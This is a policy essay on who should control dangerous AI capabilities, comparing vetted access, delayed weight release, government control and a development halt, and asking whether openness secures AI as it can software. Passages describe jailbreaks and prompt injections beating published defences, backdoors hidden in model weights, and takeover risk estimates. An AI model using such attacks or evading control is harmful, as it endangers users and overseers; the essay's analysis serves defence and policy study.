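The argument for restriction is older than today's language models and applies to other technologies. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives it a general form. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey, for those that do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

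Nuclear weapons have been less destructive than they might have been because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments might have tried to keep this secret, but physics students would eventually have worked it out. Some people would then have used the bombs for revenge, for money or to see what would happen, destroying many cities.

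Bostrom hypothesises that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to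 this group.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

A technology does not have to be very easy to use to be a black ball. Suppose five moderately skilled people needed a year to make a weapon with it. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a germ that would kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. An AI model could therefore be too dangerous to publish even if most people who downloaded it could do nothing terrible with it.

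One of Bostrom's suggestions closely resembles the case for closed models. He writes that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But he does not expect secrecy to last, since other people can rediscover what one group conceals. Restricting information is at best a stopgap, though it can help if it gives people time to develop protection before the dangerous technology spreads.

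Rivals may also refuse to wait until a risk is understood. During the Second World War the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated it would not. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the American bomb project would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

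Bostrom thinks general protection would require far more effective policing and global government. In an extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Such surveillance could help tyrants put down rebellions and make people afraid to say or do anything unusual. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth these drawbacks.

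The economist Robin Hanson replied that there was little reason to think the world was becoming more vulnerable, and he also warned against relying too much on governance in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018).

Keeping a model closed is much milder than Bostrom's surveillance state, but it shares some of its features, since a few companies hold the technology and watch how everyone else uses it. If open-weight models kept catching up, withholding the best models would no longer be enough. Governments that still wanted to prevent misuse would have to control who could own powerful computers or monitor what people did with them. Someone who supports withholding weights but would never accept such controls has to hope that the delay gives defenders enough time.

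## Positions between full release and permanent closure

A developer can let some people use a dangerous capability without letting everyone download the model. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their models that are best at hacking. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, kept a model's weights private for about two weeks in August 2026 while security partners tried it, and then published them. Other people don't think companies should make these decisions. Some would hand them to governments, and some would stop everyone from building more powerful models.

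### Checking users first

The idea of vetted access goes back to "Structured access", a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. It proposed that outsiders use a model only through an interface the developer controlled, so that the developer could limit what they did and they could not alter the model to avoid those limits.

Developers can already filter requests made through an ordinary interface, but filtering works poorly for requests that involve hacking. A program's owner and a criminal may both ask a model, in the same words, to find a way into the program. A filter based only on the request has to block both or neither. If the model's developer also knows who is asking and why, it can treat them differently.

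Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose itself. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners that received the model in April 2026, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June the company added about 150 more, from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

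A freelance researcher would not meet that description but could apply to Anthropic's wider scheme, which has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
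| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | A general model without the usual filters on security work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals whose work includes advanced attack research | A model trained for hacking that seldom refuses |

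Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants must provide. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access must submit a passport or similar document and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number, and declare that its staff log in with more than a password and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

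For Red Team Access, a company must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and it must prove that it does red-team work. A testing firm might cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Approval loosens the safeguards but does not remove them all. At every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. It normally keeps members' prompts and the model's answers to check for misuse. For the Mythos models, it keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If the company sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion".

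Approved firms may not pass the model on to their clients either. A security company can get separate permission to use it on customers' behalf, but its own staff must run the model and check the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that people with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, which they cannot do if they receive only a finished repair. Anthropic now offers Mythos to many more customers this way, through products that scan code and suggest fixes.

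OpenAI's two tiers correspond to two kinds of safeguard, filters on its servers and trained refusals. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters but with the trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in hacking that also makes it refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model answered a set of advanced requests, such as explaining how to get past a login or combine several flaws into one attack. Sol answered 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. In one example, a user asked for a tool to decrypt Chrome's cookies on a Mac, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped.

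These figures measure how readily the models comply with requests more than how skilled they are. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on some of OpenAI's hacking tests, but Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Anthropic's models are a clearer example. Fable 5.2, available to anyone, and Mythos 5.2, available only to vetted users, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Daybreak applicants prove their identity, make legal declarations and accept limits on what they may use the models for, and OpenAI monitors their activity. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone does not give access to the models. Consultancies and security firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can use the models on behalf of clients. Access stays with the approved firm, and depending on the work there may be logs,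 human supervision and an agreed list of systems to test (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

The main objection is that a private company chooses the defenders. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, take part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. A competitor not admitted must use weaker models or models that refuse some requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* links to an earlier article that called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity.

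In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares Anthropic's vetting to the checks banks make on their customers, and finds it unclear whether the company is worried about safety or its own legal liability. The law requires banks to make those checks, whereas Anthropic wrote its own rules. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but only to Anthropic.

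The rules also favour people with credentials. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can get Defense Access, but not permission to write attack tools. A small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for a year and must employ at least two certified testers. Such requirements are hard to avoid, because criminals will also claim to be defenders, and a scheme that accepted every claim without proof would be no different from open access.

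SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had joined Glasswing. NATO takes part as a user and has no say over who else gets access, but the US government does, which may worry members outside the United States. When it let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 after the shutdown in June, the company announced that it had restored the model for a set of American organisations.

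Most of these complaints are about who does the vetting. An independent panel could publish criteria and hear appeals, and the hospital or volunteer it approved would get the same model. The panel would not help researchers who want to study the weights, since vetted users still reach the model only through an interface.

### Publishing later

Vetted access is easier to defend as a temporary measure. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and it wanted defenders to be ready by then. A developer that believes in open weights can apply the same reasoning by planning to give selected defenders the model first, then release the weights to everyone once the defenders have had time to use it.

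Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but Z.ai wrote on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that its hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights later that month.

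Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai presented its plan as a challenge to Anthropic's. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed companies should not control them. Z.ai competes with those companies, so it gains customers if people agree.

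Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test the model and train it to refuse more requests. Its partners can search their own software for flaws and repair them. The developer can also sell access through its own interface and learn how people try to misuse the model while it can still respond. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was selling this kind of access before the weights came out.

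Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive security functions, but conceded that its control would end once the weights were public. As noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai sets the terms of the security review its licence requires of the largest hosting companies. But someone who runs the model on their own machines to break into a bank faces no such review.

How long the gap should last depends on its purpose. Two weeks may be enough for a round of tests, but repairing software takes much longer. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the hard part was now checking, reporting and getting them fixed. If programmers could fix 500 a week, 10,000 flaws would take twenty weeks. Users must then install the updates, which some hospitals with old equipment will put off for years, so on this reasoning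 even a six-month gap is short.

Others will want a short gap, because Z.ai has several rivals that might publish an equally dangerous model first. Defenders outside the partner programme, who often have the least money and the oldest software, also go without Z.ai's model during the gap.

The strongest complaint against delayed release is that the developer decides the terms alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, objects that companies use their own judgement, without shared standards, to decide whether to release open-weight models. A company losing customers to a rival has a reason to shorten the delay. A developer could instead hold back the weights until programmers had fixed most of the flaws the partners found. Z.ai announced a fixed delay of about two weeks.

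The delay did not satisfy OpenAI either. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If attackers still have the advantage when the delay ends, the developer has only postponed the harm.

### Putting governments in charge

Supporters of public control think companies should not choose the defenders or the release dates, because everyone else has to live with the consequences. US senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, that the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Some people inside the companies agree with much of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being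 Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wants democratic processes to decide how fast AI advances. Wolfe adds that voters and officials can't decide anything unless the companies tell them what they are training and using internally.

The mildest position is government testing. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a US Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would test whether systems can work alone for long periods, match people at most mental tasks or change themselves to escape human control. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

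The forecasting group AI Futures Project would have the government go much further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes several ways to control how fast companies develop more capable models:

- **Limits on computing power.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised other work as safety research would then pay for it and share the benefits with its competitors.
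- **Limits on AI that does AI research.** Companies could use a model for their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get new models before the companies could use them to build the next ones.
- **Limits on risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The government would set a maximum.

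The group prefers the limit on risk, if governments can make it work, because a company could then advance quickly whenever it showed that doing so was safe. Its example is a maximum risk of 1% per company per month, a threshold it calls enormously high. Three companies at that limit for a year and a half would together run a risk of about 42%. The group arrived at the 1% figure by assuming that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% risk of AI taking over, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States.

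Other proposals are international. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and restrict their use. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with American law and extending it to other countries as early as possible.

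None of this settles whether weights should be open. A public authority could test a model and then clear it for publication, reserve it for vetted users or forbid it. A company could not make that choice to suit its business.

Opponents fear that a government would misuse this power. A president who decides which companies may train models can favour friends and punish critics, and may want the best hacking models for the country's own spies. The AI Futures Project concedes that risk estimates are subjective, so a government could use them against a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to every frontier company equally. The companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe. An international body would make it harder for any one government to abuse the system, but rival powers would have to agree to it. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American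 proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### A halt for everyone

The arrangements described so far all assume that someone can safely hold the most powerful models. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often doubt this. If nobody knows how to make such a system do what people want, it is dangerous even to its own developer, before anyone decides whether to publish the weights.

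On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The number had passed 1,300 when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

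The signatories expect AI to take over much of AI research, and think progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose its customers and the danger would remain. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Sam Altman similarly said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

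Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was far too soft. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2–20% chance of collapse and others more than 90%. The authorities would close such a bridge at once, he says, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger words, but thinks many of the signatories would not have agreed to them.

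Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, would keep the pause in place until a new federal agency had written safety rules and was ready to review models. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

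Someone could easily sign the employees' statement but oppose the bill. The statement would give governments the option of slowing AI later, and its signatories need not agree on when to use that option. The bill would use it now and permanently rule out superintelligence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could also affect open-weight models well before any system far exceeds human ability. It covers any system that matches human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the definition might include models already on sale. It would be especially problematic for open-weight developers, since anyone can modify their models and the new agency could not supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from privately held copies.

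Even so, most people who want a halt don't campaign against open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a blogger who worries about superintelligence, reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. A few support policies that would rule out open weights, but they treat this as a side effect. OpenAI both endorsed the employees' statement and signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

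The essay gives two reasons for neutrality. The first is that open models lag behind closed ones by about six months, by its estimate. If the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people and help them prepare. The second is that criminals who use open models will do visible damage, and governments will then react, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A superintelligence would try to hide its intentions until it could win, so people have to prepare for it in advance, and campaigners should save their political influence for that. The essay concedes that waiting for governments to react could fail for biological weapons if AI improved so fast that the first attack was already a catastrophe.

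The main difficulty with a halt is enforcing it, since those who continue in secret gain most when the others stop. Even a perfectly enforced halt would not remove the models people already have. The simplest version the AI Futures Project describes would make companies use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. Mythos 5.2 and every downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 would still be able to break into computers, and governments and companies would still have to decide who may use the closed models.

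### The positions compared

| Position | Who may use the dangerous capability | Who may inspect the model | Who may revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone with the hardware or a willing host | Anyone, including its weights | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Delayed release | Chosen partners at first, then anyone | The developer and chosen testers at first, then anyone | The developer, until it publishes the weights |
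| Vetted access | People and organisations the developer approves | The developer and testers it admits | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
| Public control | Whoever the authority permits | The authority and its appointed assessors | The authority, except for weights already public |
| Halt for everyone | Present users of existing models, and nobody for more powerful ones | Inspectors who check that the halt is holding | Governments for closed models, and nobody for weights already public |
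| Permanent closure | The developer's own staff | The developer and testers it admits | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |

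## Whether openness makes AI more secure, as it can for software

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of computer security. The July 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft said that open-source software had "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and its signatories expect the same of AI. Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design to keep it safe, and engineers have distrusted it for more than a century. If closed AI relies on security through obscurity, the laboratories are repeating an old mistake.

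The accusation is partly right. A closed developer keeps several things secret, and the traditional rule against secrecy applies to only some of them.

### A rule about keys

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in *La Cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short piece of information that sets it up for particular messages. Kerckhoffs also wanted soldiers to be able to change the key whenever they liked.

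An army that issues a cipher to thousands of people will sooner or later lose a manual or a clerk to the enemy. If only the key has to be secret, the army can change it the same evening, whereas replacing a secret design means inventing a new cipher and retraining everyone. Cryptographers can also calculate how long it would take to try every possible random key, but nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to guess a design. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, gives both reasons for preferring secret keys.

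Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of "open design", protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

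An army can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep its cipher secret as an extra obstacle, as long as the cipher would remain secure if exposed. Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that published code has fewer flaws. Neither his principle nor theirs requires anyone to give away what the system protects, so a bank could publish the design of its vault and keep the money inside.

A laboratory could likewise publish how it guards its servers and still keep the weights secret. Withholding weights is therefore not security through obscurity by itself. But weights make a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because a soldier can change a stolen key, while a laboratory cannot stop a stolen copy of the weights from working. And a laboratory does rely on obscurity if its filter stops dangerous requests only as long as nobody knows what it detects.

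### Why openness can help both sides equally

Access to a program's code helps defenders repair its flaws and attackers exploit them. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Ross Anderson, 2002) argued that in an ideal world it helps both equally.

Suppose a large program has many flaws, and testers trigger a particular one *r* times per hour on average. The chance that this flaw remains after *t* hours of testing is *e*^(−*rt*), so on average it contributes *r* × *e*^(−*rt*) to the program's failure rate. Common flaws contribute almost nothing because testers have probably found and fixed them, and extremely rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever cause failures. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that testers would trigger about once in *t* hours, each of which contributes about 0.37/*t*. If the number of such flaws stays about the same as *t* grows, the failure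 rate is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the code's initial quality, so doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose people find flaws four times faster when they can read the code. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (Anderson, 2005) cites an estimate of three to five times for mature software. The table shows how long an attacker would need, on average, to find a flaw if *K* is 10 and testers have spent 10,000 hours on the program.

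| | Attackers have the code | Attackers lack the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers had the code** | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| **Testers lacked the code** | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |

If everyone has the code, the failure rate is 10/10,000, or one failure per 1,000 hours. If nobody has it, the testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,500 hours with the code. More flaws remain, but the attacker also works at a quarter of the speed, so finding one again takes 1,000 hours.

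The other two results also follow from the formula. A company does best if it tests with the code and attackers lack it. Anderson expected this advantage to shrink quickly, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do more testing than a few dozen employees. A company does worst if its testers lacked the code and attackers have stolen it. An AI laboratory moves towards this case if its outside testers use only an interface and someone then steals the weights, although its own staff will have tested with the weights.

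Anderson's result requires enough flaws for the statistics to work. It also assumes that flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. He listed many ways in which real systems differ:

- Repairs are often slow. IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.
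- Attackers need only one flaw. If a program has a million flaws that each appear once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the attacker's.
- Some code is better, and some testers are more effective. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing.
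- Flaws can be related. The processors that protect bank card PINs received little outside attention for most of their first twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

The assumption that flaws are repaired immediately matters most for AI. If a developer cannot repair downloaded copies of a model, finding its flaws faster helps attackers more than Anderson's ideal case suggests.

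### When secrecy works

In a 2004 article, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile the military view that disclosure helps the enemy with the view among security engineers that secrecy gives a false sense of safety. He classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
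|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source, such as code that many experts review | Information sharing, such as banks' warnings to one another about a new fraud |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain, such as a street map | Military, such as a troopship's route |

The most important difference between the military and open-source cases is how many times an attacker can try. An army that walks into a hidden minefield may not get a second chance. But hackers can test a firewall thousands of times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so hiding how the firewall works protects it only briefly. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), had already distinguished first-time attacks from repeated ones and considered how knowledge spreads among attackers.

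Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them all to install a patch. An army can send confidential instructions to its own troops, but the developer of a popular program usually can't alert its users to a flaw without making it public.

A closed AI model falls between the minefield and the firewall. Attackers can send it many requests, but the developer can monitor them and ban the senders. A secret filter will gradually lose its value, because attackers can open new accounts and share successful prompts. With an open-weight model, attackers can try millions of prompts on their own machines without anyone noticing. On Swire's account, keeping the weights closed therefore gives the developer some protection, because it makes attempts slower and easier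 to detect.

### What happened to open software

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is one of the best examples of security through openness. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new cipher. It accepted fifteen candidates and published their designs so that anyone, including rival designers, could try to break them. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, and it became the most widely used cipher of its kind.

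AI has already contributed to this sort of public testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither finding affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was still choosing new ones. Opening a design before anyone depends on it lets people find weaknesses like HAWK's while they can still reject the design.

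Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that researchers announced in April 2014, is a less encouraging case. About half a million trusted websites were using this open-source software to encrypt their traffic. A server was supposed to repeat a short message back to a visitor, but it did not check that the message was as long as the visitor claimed. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for more than two years, but very few people were paid to read it, and the project had only one full-time developer.

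Companies then gave OpenSSL more money and staff. By the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes per month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Openness made this easier because outsiders could join in, but the code had been just as open when hardly anyone was checking it.

The XZ Utils backdoor was a deliberate attack on open-source software. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a small program for compressing files, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let its creator take over many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He reported the backdoor before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the release that contained it.

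The project's openness allowed a stranger to become a maintainer, but it also allowed Freund to investigate without asking anyone's permission. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in compressed test files, which were public but which nobody could understand by reading them. The weights of an open-weight model are also public, and nobody can read them like a program. Researchers can examine such a model, but patient inspection is far from enough to find a backdoor in it.

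These cases are too few to show whether programs usually become safer with age. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) found that the available data could not rule out that flaws are discovered at a constant rate over long periods. If a program has an almost endless supply of flaws, repairing one barely improves it, while announcing the flaw makes every unrepaired copy easy to attack.

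Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) using OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected vulnerability reports for fifteen versions over seven and a half years and searched the code's history to find when each flaw first appeared. Of 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. The high number is explained in part by how little the code changed, since 61% of the code in the last version had stayed the same since then.

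Reports of these old flaws fell from 55 in the first seven release periods to 29 in the last seven. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but it was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. They could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so a drop in effort could explain some of the decline.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both programs became more secure, but their developers did not necessarily write safer new code. Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD, although both are open source.

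This is good evidence that prolonged attention can make open software safer, but weak evidence that openness was the cause, because neither study compared these programs with closed versions of the same code. Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into open and closed versions, which would be a better test.

### Methods, flaws and weights

An AI developer can publish its safety methods, the flaws people find in a model, or the model's weights, each without the others.

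The case for openness is strongest for safety methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Outsiders could expose this overconfidence because the designers had described their methods. A closed laboratory can also publish its methods and withhold only the details it can easily change, such as a filter's exact settings.

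Disclosing flaws can also make AI more secure, but only if whoever runs the model wants them fixed. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give the vendor time to prepare a patch before they publish. A closed model's developer can respond to a jailbreak in the same way, although blocking one prompt often leaves similar ones that still work. An open-weight model's developer can release a corrected version, but criminals who want to use the jailbreak will keep the old version. If the flaw is a hidden backdoor, however, a hospital using the model will want the backdoor removed, so disclosure can help the hospital much as it would with ordinary software.

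Publishing a model's weights reveals how the system works and also gives others its abilities. Toby Shevlane, who later proposed structured access, and Allan Dafoe examined what this means for security in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), written after the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. They noticed that supporters of immediate publication had borrowed arguments from computer security. For example, two master's students who published their own version of GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about one month before disclosing them.

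Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, it usually fixes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building by hand.

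Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits, which can be even harder to change than hardware such as locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers could also test their fakes against a public detector and use only those it misses.

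Published knowledge is most useful to people who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have produced it themselves. Releasing weights greatly enlarges this group because users don't have to pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They called their analysis preliminary, supported it with examples rather than measurements, and left out benefits other than security.

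Their reasoning, like Amodei's, implies that biology is a greater worry than hacking, because defenders can patch software but may have no vaccine for a new virus. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has no vaccine.

### What researchers can do with weights

Supporters of open weights can reply that this leaves out the model's own faults. The July letter's signatories expect a broad community of researchers to find such faults and develop safeguards, and some of this research does require access to the weights.

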